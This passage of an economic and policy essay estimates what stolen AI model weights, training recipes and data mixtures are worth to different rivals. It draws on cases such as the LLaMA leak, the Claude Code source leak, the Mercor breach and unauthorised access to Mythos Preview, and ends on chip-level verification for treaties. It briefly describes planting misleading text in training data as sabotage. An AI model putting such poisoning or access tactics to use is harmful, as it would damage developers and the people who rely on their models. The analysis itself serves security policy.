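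All these measurements cover only released models. In July 2026, scaling01 argued that K3 seemed to have caught up partly because American developers were holding back their best models. By scaling01's estimate, Moonshot or Z.ai would need about 8.6 to 8.8 months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. K3.1 Pro may have matched it sooner. Its weights came out in November, seven months after the announcement, and on Raschka's index it beat Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 considers only slightly weaker than Mythos Preview.

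The measured lags also reflect help that followers received. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, companies train on answers from their rivals' models (distillation), and some thefts may have gone unnoticed. On Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01 finds that Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, despite having less computing power. Distillation is one possible reason, but following is also easier than leading, and developers can train towards popular tests. Nobody has separated these effects, so a four-month lag doesn't prove that a follower working alone could rediscover a leader's methods in four months.

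The observed lag is still the right one for a competitor considering one more theft, because its rivals will keep hiring, distilling and releasing free models whether or not it steals. If developers cut off those channels and the lag grew from four months to eight, the stolen model in the example above would be worth $30 million instead of $23 million.

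## What have real leaks, lawsuits and sales shown?

There is no public case of a stolen frontier model where the thief's profits could be measured, which would be the best evidence of what a leak is worth. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The best-known incidents of 2026 exposed a product's source code, a data contractor's files and access to an unreleased model, but none has been shown to have exposed a closed model's weights.

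That is weak evidence that no theft has happened, since a competitor could be using stolen weights in private. The known leaks also overrepresent material that somebody posted publicly, which is worth less to any one rival than a secret copy.

### Two models that leaked

Meta offered LLaMA's weights to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, an anonymous user posted a link to a copy on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download all the models. Training the largest, with 65 billion parameters, had taken about 1 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which would cost roughly $2 million at $2 per chip-hour.

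Hobbyists benefited most. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smallest model on a laptop, and others soon trained versions for conversation. Not all of this depended on the leak, since researchers could still apply to Meta for a copy. Established companies had less use for the files because Meta's licence forbade commercial use, and a product built on them would have risked a lawsuit.

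Meta lost no sales, because it wasn't selling LLaMA. In a memo leaked that May, a Google engineer argued that Meta had come out ahead because so many outsiders were improving its model without being paid. In July Meta released Llama 2 and let most businesses use it for free. A company that had secretly built on the leaked weights would have had less than five months before its competitors could legally build on a better model.

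A smaller leak came in January 2024, when somebody uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model leaked by an employee of an early customer. Mistral had made it by further training Meta's Llama 2. The file was a compressed copy, with each weight rounded to save space. Hobbyists praised it and combined it with other models. Mensch didn't demand its removal but suggested that the uploader credit Mistral.

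A month later Mistral launched a stronger model and a partnership with Microsoft, and by June investors valued the company at about €5.8 billion, roughly three times its valuation the previous December. Mistral may have lost some customers because of the leak, but evidently not enough to worry investors.

In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders, so neither leak shows how well a leading company protects a model it keeps to itself. Neither model was the best available. Both cases fit the substitute rule, but they provide little evidence about the weights of an unreleased model with no free equivalent.

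### Claude Code's source code

On 30 March 2026 Anthropic published a routine update to Claude Code, its programming tool, and accidentally included a file that let outsiders recover the source code. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the code had more than 512,000 lines in about 1,900 files. Anthropic withdrew the package, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies.

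The code Anthropic leaked was for its AI coding tool's harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, lets it use other programs and limits what it may do. Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026) reports that the model's weights did not leak, but that a competitor could work out how the harness operates and improve its own product. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) adds that the files contained internal data on model performance and dozens of finished but unreleased features, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is away.

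The list of unreleased features may have been worth more to a rival than the code. Outside developers had already reverse-engineered Claude Code, and an earlier version had exposed its source in February 2025. OpenAI and Google publish the code of their own command-line tools, so a rival could build a working harness from one of those without infringing Anthropic's copyright. The feature list had no such substitute, but it would lose its value as Anthropic launched the features.

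Anthropic's sales show no damage. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue (one month's sales scaled up to a year) at $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reports revenue of $4.8 billion in the first quarter and an expected $10.9 billion in the second.

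Growth this fast could hide a real loss. If the leak had cost Anthropic 1 percent of its second-quarter sales, the loss would be $109 million, but nobody could detect it in a total that had more than doubled. According to Mowshowitz, growth slowed in the third quarter, though nothing links the slowdown to the leak. Axios judged in March that the leak wouldn't sink Anthropic but gave every competitor a free engineering education.

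### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to write and grade training material for AI developers. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so its files could contain valuable data and clues to how those companies train their models.

The attack began with LiteLLM, a free program many companies use to connect their software to AI services. A group called TeamPCP hid code in it that collected passwords and other credentials. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed it was among thousands of companies affected. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then said it had taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records. It posted samples that appeared to include workplace messages and videos of contractors talking with Mercor's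 AI systems.

It is unclear how much of the stolen data was useful for training. Its four terabytes can't be compared directly with the 24 terabytes of text in Olmo 3's pretraining set, because it included video, which takes up far more space than text. Kannegieter notes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that outsiders don't know how much of it was expert-made data or information about training methods, rather than personal details about the experts.

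The hackers allegedly asked $1 million for a copy, without promising to sell to only one buyer. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so the asking price was about what it paid them every 16 hours. Kannegieter treats this as a bargain for a rival developer.

The hackers asked for $1 million, and there is no confirmed sale. That may have been a bargain, but one would expect stolen files to be priced low. A buyer can't fully inspect the data before paying, because that would mean already having it. The seller is a criminal who may be lying, other buyers may get the same files, and using them could bring a lawsuit. Suppose the files would save a developer $20 million if they contained good training tasks, but the developer thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that they do. The expected saving is $2 million, before accounting for legal risk.

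Mercor's customers took the breach more seriously than that price suggests. Meta suspended its work with the company, OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and a class action was filed on behalf of more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions over exposed personal information, including biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

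Yet Mercor kept growing. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70 percent more than a year earlier, and about 91 percent of it came from model developers, according to figures obtained by The Information and relayed in the Chinese report *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Meta had still not resumed work with Mercor in July. That month Mercor was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of the previous October, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

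These figures measure harm to Mercor and are a poor guide to what its customers lost. If a competitor learned from the files which tasks Anthropic was commissioning, that would harm Anthropic without changing Mercor's revenue.

### Access to Mythos

A small group in a private chat reportedly used information from the breach, though not to train a model. In April 2026 the group got into Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that only about 40 organisations were supposed to have. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor.

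The group could use Mythos but didn't have its weights. Intruders with this kind of access don't need their own servers to run the model, as they would with stolen weights, but the owner can see the traffic and shut it off. The group was reportedly still using the model two weeks after the announcement, though not for cyberattacks. A competitor with the same access could have tested the model or collected answers to train on months before it could buy anything similar.

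An earlier intrusion came closer to a leak of recipes. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their technology, but not into the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, and the press first reported the incident in July 2024. No one has traced a rival's model to it. Conversations like these could reveal a promising method, but not the code to implement it.

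### Employees who took files

Most court cases involve employees rather than hackers. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between 2022 and 2023. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of trade secret theft.

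The files described Google's chips, the networks connecting them and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. They were not model weights or data mixtures. They would mainly help a company that wanted to build its own computing infrastructure, and that company would also need the hardware, factories or suppliers. The conviction establishes that Ding stole secrets, but it doesn't show that any competitor profited from them.

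The first Chinese company had offered Ding about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. The offer was for a job, so the salary can't show what the company thought the files were worth or whether it knew about them.

Elon Musk's xAI has brought two related cases. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he copied secrets about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily restricted what work he could do for a competitor. In September xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it hired xAI staff to obtain source code and knowledge of how xAI builds data centres so quickly. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. Her main objection was that xAI described misconduct by departing employees but did not plausibly allege that OpenAI had told them to take the secrets or had used the secrets.

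An engineer may lawfully use general skill and experience at a new employer but may not bring confidential files. This distinction makes it hard to measure what rivals gain from staff moves. Someone who remembers that an experiment failed can save the new employer from repeating it, and with nothing written down, the old employer would struggle to prove it.

In an older dispute over self-driving cars, Waymo, a sister company of Google, accused Uber of benefiting from about 14,000 files that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded before leaving the company. Uber settled in February 2018 by giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million and agreeing not to use Waymo's confidential technology. The settlement also ended a damaging trial, so the amount doesn't reflect the value of the files alone.

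### How American courts value a stolen secret

Suppose a company steals training code that it could have written itself in a year for $40 million. It launches a product at once and earns $2 million a month for three years. A court could approach this in several ways:

| Measure | What the court estimates | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided development cost | What the thief would have spent on its own version | $40 million |
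| Head start | Profit during the year it would otherwise have spent developing | $24 million |
| Reasonable royalty | What the two sides would have agreed for a licence | Perhaps $32 million |

The thief earns $72 million in all. If it had written the code itself, it would have spent $40 million and earned $48 million from only two years of sales, for a profit of $8 million. Stealing therefore gained it $64 million, the sum of the first two lines of the table. I calculated the royalty in the table by assuming that the companies would have split that gain equally, though a real negotiation could end differently.

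An owner might not recover the full $64 million, because it has to prove each part and courts disagree about when avoided costs count. In the TriZetto case, the appeals court in New York refused to award them, partly because an order already barred Syntel from using the secrets. But in 2022 the appeals court in Philadelphia upheld an award against a Chinese glass company that had obtained PPG Industries' secrets about aircraft windows. Although the company had not sold any windows made with them, the trial judge counted the $8.8 million it had saved on research and tripled it to about $26.4 million.

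The disagreement could decide an AI case. In the example where a free model matches the stolen one after four months, the thief earns $23 million. If the owner had spent $350 million on the final training run, a court following PPG might consider a much larger sum than the thief gained. A court following TriZetto might award no avoided costs if the owner still had its customers and the thief had to stop using the weights. A large verdict therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the secret was worth that much to the rival.

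Tripling is possible because federal law lets a judge add up to twice the ordinary damages when the theft was wilful and malicious. That makes it possible to say when damages alone would deter a thief:

*Expected payment = chance of losing in court × 3 × gain*

If the ordinary award equals the gain, stealing loses money on average once the chance of losing in court exceeds one in three. That chance may be much lower for a competitor that runs stolen weights only on its own servers, in a country that doesn't enforce American judgments. Prison sentences and lost customers also deter theft, but mostly by people and companies the courts can reach.

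### Does distillation count as theft?

Federal law defines a trade secret as information that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect and that has value because others don't know it. A rival misappropriates a secret by acquiring it through improper means, such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation or inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are not improper under the law.

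A company accused of distillation could argue that it bought answers the owner was selling to everyone, and that learning from a product is ordinary reverse engineering. It could add that it never obtained the owner's weights, since its own model has different ones. The owner could reply that the company misrepresented itself by opening accounts under false names, and that it asked millions of questions to recover something no ordinary customer receives.

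*Compulife v. Newman*, a case about insurance prices, gives the owner some support. Anyone could get a quote from Compulife's website, but a hacker hired by a competitor used a program to collect more than 43 million in four days. The federal appeals court in Atlanta ruled in 2020 that taking so much of a database could be misappropriation even though each quote was public. In 2024 it upheld a judgment for Compulife.

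The comparison is imperfect because a rival can copy a database by collecting enough quotes, but can't copy a model's weights by collecting its answers. The model's owner would have to persuade a court that what the rival took, perhaps the model's hidden reasoning or its skill at some task, was itself a secret. That argument would be stronger for reasoning that the company deliberately conceals than for finished answers that customers may publish.

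A breach of contract claim is simpler if the terms of service forbid training a competing model, but the owner would still have to prove its loss and collect the money. eSecurity Planet reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies in September of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Proving a loss and collecting from those companies could be difficult.

### What buyers pay for models and people

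Companies also buy these assets openly. Most of the prices below come from press reports, because the parties did not publish their contracts:

| Deal | Reported price | What the price also bought |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's use of Google's Gemini, from 2026 | About $1 billion a year | Customisation, later versions and the right to use the model openly |
| Microsoft and Inflection, 2024 | About $650 million | Most of Inflection's staff and a promise not to sue over hiring them |
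| Google and Character.AI, 2024 | About $2.7 billion | The founders and some of their researchers |
| Meta's offer to Matt Deitke, 2025 | About $250 million over four years | His future work |
| Meta's offer to Ruoming Pang, 2025 | Over $200 million over several years | His future work and his ability to lead a large team |

Apple's deal with Google comes closest to a price for weights. According to press reports, Google agreed to supply a model with about 1.2 trillion parameters for Apple's assistant, Siri, for $1 billion a year, or about $83 million a month. If Apple had a stolen copy instead, and a free model caught up after four months, the copy would replace at most about $330 million of those payments. The actual figure would be lower, because the fee also covers help from Google and legal permission to use the model. Apple also has so many users that it could hardly hide a stolen model.

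In the other two licensing deals, the buyers were mostly paying for staff. Microsoft already had the right to use OpenAI's models, and Google had its own, so neither had much need for the models it licensed. Both deals also gave the sellers' investors their money back without a formal takeover. Dividing $2.7 billion by the size or cost of Character.AI's models would therefore be almost useless for estimating what their weights were worth.

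Deitke was 24 and had worked at the Allen Institute before helping to found a start-up. Meta could have read much of his earlier research for free, so it was presumably paying mainly for what he might do next. His case suggests that the salaries were not payment for recipes, even though Pang had led the team that built Apple's models. Such offers also keep a researcher away from rivals and may attract others who want to work with them.

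A training recipe could be worth far more than an employee's salary without raising that salary much. If 50 employees know the same recipe, a competitor needs to hire only one of them, so each has reason to accept less than the recipe is worth before a colleague does. Pay would then depend as much on how many people know the recipe as on how much it would save the competitor.

### What buyers pay for data

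Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit, a discussion site, about $60 million a year to use its text. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Both buyers got a continuing supply of new material and protection from a dispute over using it. OpenAI also got the right to show News Corp's journalism in its answers. A stolen archive would come without the updates, the legal protection or the right to display the text.

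Post-training data costs more per item because people make it to order. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子. That comes to roughly $410 million for the first half of 2026, or $2.3 million a day. Most of the price therefore covers expert labour, which a competitor would have to pay for unless it stole the data.

Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) gives data prices from the Chinese market. A record of how a user moved through an application can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440). A complete record of someone doing a task can sell for about 10,000 yuan (nearly $1,500). Ten thousand of the cheaper records would cost between $1.5 million and $4.4 million. The founder of one profitable software company told the reporters that an acquaintance at DeepSeek had advised him to give up on products and sell his users' data instead.

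These are quoted prices, and good and bad data can look alike in a catalogue. Huxiu reports that developers have begun to test whether purchased data improves a model, and blacklist suppliers whose data is a mess. It also reports that some buyers pay for exclusive rights. A leak would destroy the value of that exclusivity for the original buyer, even if the data remained just as useful for training.

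Chinese developers may be able to buy American expert data without needing a leak. The six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to a Forbes estimate relayed in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The estimate covers several kinds of data work, with no separate figure for reinforcement-learning environments. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to win Chinese developers as clients (The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*).

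Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, have criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive has rejected accusations that the company helps those clients copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A supplier can help one client without handing over another's files, because its staff already know which kinds of task the leading developers order and how to check the results. They can use that experience when they design a new client's order.

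## Does the answer depend on who receives the leak?

A method that makes final training runs 5 percent cheaper would save MiniMax about $1.6 million a year, since Denain and Wu's estimates imply that it spent about $32 million on those runs. The same method could save OpenAI $125 million, if half of its $50 billion of computing for 2026 goes to research and training and a tenth of that half goes to final runs.

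Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke in 2025 of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Council on Foreign Relations transcript). That figure is believable for a buyer the size of OpenAI but far too high for one the size of MiniMax. Amodei was also asking for government help against espionage, which gave him a reason to choose a large number.

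Other experts have compared the value of recipes and weights, usually assuming that the thief is a rival state with a large AI programme.

### Aschenbrenner's case for the recipe

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that within a few years, algorithmic secrets such as training recipes would matter more than a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. He was writing about whether China could keep up with American companies in building AGI, AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

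He started from the rate of progress. Better algorithms were cutting the computing needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of 3.2. A country that can't learn the leader's methods falls behind by that factor every year:

*Equivalent increase in computing = 10^(0.5 × years of lead)*

A two-year lead is worth a cluster ten times larger, and a four-year lead is worth one a hundred times larger. Because American companies had stopped publishing their advances, Aschenbrenner expected them to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. He estimated that American export controls on chips roughly tripled China's computing costs, so about a year's worth of leaked methods would offset the increase.

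He also thought developers would soon run out of text to train on. After that, more chips wouldn't help a country that lacked a new method, such as reinforcement learning or synthetic data, and companies were working on those in private.

He was right that reinforcement learning would come next, but OpenAI had its method to itself for only about four months before DeepSeek matched most of its results. Followers have since trailed by roughly four to eight months, depending on the test. By his formula, a lead of that length is equivalent to having 1.5 to 2.2 times as much computing power. His defenders could reply that the lag is short because secrets keep leaking. The measured lags can't rule that out, and he did call leaks the most likely way for China to stay competitive.

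Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested the importance of private methods more directly. They collected 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and fitted a formula to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exams:

*ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training computing) + period + developer + model*

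The period term covers methods that the whole field adopted. The developer term covers whatever one company does better across all its models, and the model term covers everything else. Dividing an advantage by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of computing power. Microsoft's advantage over small developers was 1.41, so it needed about a sixtieth of the computing power to get the same scores.

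The table splits two improvements into these parts. In the left column, the best model's score rises from 30.2 to 84.6 percent. In the right column, a model with a fiftieth of the computing does slightly better than an early one that scored 16.6 percent:

| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
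| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiarities of the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |

OpenAI's advantage over Meta in the left column is equivalent to having a little over twice as much computing power, while computing power grew about 5,000-fold. Private methods mattered much more for making small models efficient.

This is evidence against Aschenbrenner's larger figures, but not decisive evidence. The study left out reasoning models, which use the kind of method he had in mind. It relied on outside estimates of the computing behind closed models, and its estimate of OpenAI's advantage is so uncertain that the true value could be zero. The developer term also includes good datasets and answers from teacher models, so Microsoft's lead may come as much from phi's synthetic textbooks as from any recipe.

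### What RAND's experts rated

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a thief could use stolen weights immediately, without further research. Know-how gives what they call a "generative advantage", because a developer can apply it to one model after another. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards.

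That advantage depends on having the computing power, data and engineers to train models, though a thief without them could still use the know-how to fill one particular gap.

The study drew on 20 experts in AI research, safety and security. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten contributed separately. The team also held follow-up interviews. The experts judged which methods of theft were feasible for attackers ranging from an amateur with $1,000 to a state agency with $1 billion. The team converted the experts' yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale and compared each threat with the defences against it.

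The experts therefore rated thefts and defences, not the value of what a thief would get. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that they do not measure the damage from particular thefts. Their comparison of weights and know-how is sensible, but the ratings don't test it.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts more emphasis on weights, because they are the end product of everything a developer has spent and would let a thief skip the research. It warns that a theft could erase years of technological advantage. That would be true for a thief who had no alternative, but one who could download a free model a few months behind the stolen one would gain only those months.

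### Easy to steal is not the same as valuable

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which China steals the weights of an American model. In its companion piece, *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimates that a spy would need to take about 1 kilobyte of algorithmic secrets a month, compared with 2 terabytes for weights. He calls this a millionfold difference, but 2 terabytes is 2 billion kilobytes.

A kilobyte is about 170 words, which an employee could memorise. Dean thinks a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get it. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, also says algorithmic secrets are much harder to protect than weights, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says developers probably neglect these secrets more than they neglect weights.

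None of this shows what the secrets are worth. Dean's kilobyte is one kilobyte out of the 10 most useful that a company produced in the past month. It would help a developer that already understood the previous months' work, but might mean nothing to anyone else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easily its owner can protect it. An overheard phone call could reveal the central idea of the transformer, while long, company-specific code might be hard to copy but useless elsewhere.

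Ease of theft affects what a thief goes after. Suppose a recipe is worth $100 million to a competitor and a set of weights is worth $300 million. If an attempt to steal the recipe has a 50 percent chance of success and an attempt to steal the weights has a 5 percent chance, the expected gain is $50 million for the recipe and $15 million for the weights. The competitor would try for the less valuable recipe.

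If a secret is easy to steal, several thieves may get it, and none of them would gain an advantage over the others. But secrets that are quick to explain don't always leak. Aschenbrenner notes that some trading firms have kept the secrets behind their edge for years, even though an employee could explain them in an hour-long conversation.

### Four recipients

**A rival at the frontier** already has a model about as good as those its competitors sell, and it could lose customers and staff if anyone found out it had stolen one. The weights of a model on sale to the public are therefore worth little to it, but those of an unreleased model well ahead of its own could be worth a great deal.

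A rival that can afford very large training runs can use a leaked recipe immediately. If it would have discovered the 5 percent saving itself after four months, the leak is worth about $42 million of the $125 million, plus any profit from releasing a better model sooner. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that some methods also save far more in very large runs than in small ones, which makes them more useful to this rival. The data mixture adds little, because the rival has its own data and can test proportions cheaply.

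**A developer with a tenth of the computing** gains more from weights, because it couldn't afford the training run. The formula fitted by Mertens and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much more:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| The leader's, or a stolen copy | 80% |
| Trained with a tenth of the computing and the leader's recipe | 65% |
| Trained with a tenth of the computing and methods half as efficient | 59% |

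The recipe recovers 6 of the 21 missing points, and the weights recover all of them. A recipe can sometimes help far more. Epoch AI estimates that R1 matched most of o1's results with perhaps a tenth of the compute.

How much the remaining gap matters depends on what customers want. By one estimate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute. At that rate, a model trained with a tenth of the leader's compute would make about 1.4 times as many errors. If the leader's model fails on 10 percent of short tasks, the other model fails on 14 percent. Once both error rates have fallen tenfold, to 1 and 1.4 percent, few customers would pay extra for the difference.

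The gap doesn't shrink for customers who want a model to work alone for as long as possible, so in that market a leaked recipe won't make up for having fewer chips. If the leader's model can handle 10-hour tasks, the smaller developer's can handle tasks of about 7 hours at the same reliability, and later the figures might be 100 and 70.

The developer could also start from a free model, as Cursor did, and use only the post-training part of the recipe, which is probably the part it would value most. A leaked data mixture is worth little to it, because searching for a good mixture costs only thousands of dollars and the developer may not have the data that the leaked one calls for.

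**A hosting firm** has chips and people who can serve models, but no research team. It can use stolen weights sooner than anyone else, although *How useful could stolen AI model weights be* suggests that the file alone might not reveal every setting the firm needs. But because the firm sells to the public, the owner can buy access and test the model. If the firm has a 50 percent chance of losing in court and paying triple damages, it should expect to pay 1.5 times what it earned. Banerjee also doubts that a thief could compete with the owner on price.

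The firm has no use for a training recipe or data mixture, except to sell them. It would benefit more from know-how about serving, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also count among the insights worth protecting. A firm that spends $100 million a year on chips for serving would save $10 million a year with a technique that cut that cost by a tenth.

**A state programme cut off from commercial access** can't buy the leader's model or easily distil it, so its best alternative is a free one. It doesn't need customers, so falling prices don't hurt it. It also wouldn't face the legal, reputational and commercial constraints that encourage developers to deploy their models safely, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Free models trail the leader by more in hacking than in general use, so the weights could be worth far more to a state that wants them for hacking than to any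 company. The state would still need chips, and a shortage would limit it most on tasks that require long reasoning. Ord worries less about the theft of a model that depends on long reasoning than about the theft of one that answers quickly.

The recipe's value depends on whether the state trains large models itself. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), Russian spies routinely steal American algorithmic secrets, but these "aren't very useful" because Russia has no major AI project, while China has one and benefits. A state may also use a recipe in ways a company wouldn't consider, such as sabotage. Thiergart warns that stolen secrets could help an adversary plan it. A list of data sources might show a saboteur where to plant misleading text.

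The table assumes that each recipient gets only one of the three:

| Recipient | Weights | Recipe | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival at the frontier | Small for a released model, because its own is about as good; large for an unreleased one that is well ahead | Large, because it can apply every saving to a huge budget | Small, because it can test proportions on its own data |
| Developer with a tenth of the computing | Large, because it can't afford the training run; small where a free model is nearly as good | Medium, because it can improve a free model but can't replace the missing chips | Small, because a search is cheap and it may lack the data |
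| Hosting firm without researchers | Medium at best, because it can serve the model quickly but can't easily hide it | Almost nothing, because it trains no models | Almost nothing, for the same reason |
| State programme without commercial access | Very large if it has chips, because it can't buy an equivalent and needn't make a profit | Large if it trains big models, small if it doesn't | Small, because it still needs the data |

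### Several secrets at once

A thief may well get some combination of weights, training recipes and data mixtures. Banerjee thinks anyone able to steal weights has probably taken many algorithmic secrets already. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence has kept track of an American company's methods for years before it steals the weights.

A thief who only wants to copy one model gains nothing from having the recipe as well as the weights. If the thief wants to build the next model, the two together are worth more than the sum of their separate values.

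Suppose a small developer would earn $23 million from stolen weights before a free model matched them. With only the recipe, it could afford to train a modest model and earn $10 million. With both, it could spend $30 million on further post-training of the stolen weights, following a recipe that suits that model. If the improved version earned another $60 million, the weights and recipe would be worth $53 million together, compared with $33 million separately.

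Moonshot lawfully used its own weights and training recipe to turn K3 into K3.1 Pro. An outsider with only K3's weights could try the same, but would have to find out which tasks, rewards and settings work. Code makes the weights and recipe even more valuable together because it contains details that documents leave out. The weights also let the thief check its work by comparing its own model with the owner's.

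The hosting firm gains from a different pair, the weights and the serving code. The code is worth little to the firm without the weights, and without the code it might need a month to get the weights running well. In the earlier example of a thief selling 10 million tasks a month, that month was worth $8 million.

A leaked data mixture is most useful together with the corpus it describes. A developer with both would not have to collect and filter the data or search for the right proportions.

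### When stolen weights speed up research

Aschenbrenner ranked recipes above weights only for the time being. He thought GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the recipe. His worst case was the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because even if China had been far behind, it could then use the model to develop its own methods.

*AI 2027* describes a milder case, in which a fictional American company has a model called Agent-1 that makes its algorithmic progress 50 percent faster. China could speed up its own research by nearly as much if it stole Agent-1. The scenario attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, so overall progress would be about 25 percent faster.

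At that rate, a thief would make 18 months of algorithmic progress in a year. If such progress halves the computing needed every eight months, then with the extra six months a $1 billion training run would match a $1.7 billion one. That gain could be worth far more than selling access to the model.

A stolen model is worth only what it adds to what the thief could do without it. If a free model already made the thief's research 30 percent faster, the stolen one would add only 2.4 months of progress over the year, and the $1 billion run would achieve as much as a $1.2 billion one. A company that can buy access to a leading model would gain even less, unless the stolen model was unreleased. A state without commercial access could otherwise use only free models.

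Chips limit the gain too. Later in the scenario, the American company runs copies of a model equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, yet its algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI. Experiments still take time, and adding programmers helps less and less. China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing in the scenario, so it couldn't run as many copies or experiments, and its engineers have to scramble to get the stolen model working efficiently. These numbers are the forecasters' guesses about imaginary models, so they are more useful for understanding how the gain would arise than for estimating its size.

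A thief may also get only one chance to steal weights. In the scenario, Chinese leaders consider whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a better model, because the American company would tighten its security after a theft. Suppose the current model is worth $1 billion to them and they have a 50 percent chance of stealing it, while the next is worth $3 billion and they have a 10 percent chance. The expected gains are $500 million and $300 million, so they should act now. A spy who steals recipes rarely faces this choice, since he can pass on a few hundred words a month for years.

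## Which of these secrets would a treaty inspector need to see?

A country that limits how its companies train AI could fall behind one that only pretends to, so an agreement would need checks. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that good checks would let the two countries slow automated AI development without naively trusting each other. But chips look the same from outside no matter what a company trains on them, so inspectors may need to know about the software and data too.

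What they need depends on the rule. The examples in this table come from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the scheme on which later proposals build:

| What the agreement limits | What inspectors have to establish | Secrets involved |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | How many operations the chips performed, and for what | Possibly none, but all three if the check repeats some of the training |
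| Training data, such as code for cyberattacks | What the data contain | Mixture and corpus |
| Training method, such as the share of reinforcement learning | How the developer trained the model | Recipe |
| The model's abilities | How well it does on agreed tests | Weights |

Ideally, no inspector would read any of these secrets. A computer would process them and report only whether the developer had complied.

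### Fingerprints and training records

In Shavit's scheme, software built into each chip occasionally saves the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory and records a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string computed from the saved data. Changing one weight changes the whole string, and nobody can work back from the string to the weights.

The developer also keeps a training transcript, which contains the code and settings, the training data in the order they were used, and copies of the weights saved along the way. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the developer must produce a transcript that accounts for every fingerprint they find. Shavit estimates that inspecting about 770 chips a year at a developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100s would give a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. A run 13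 times larger would use more of the chips, so 60 inspections a year would be enough.

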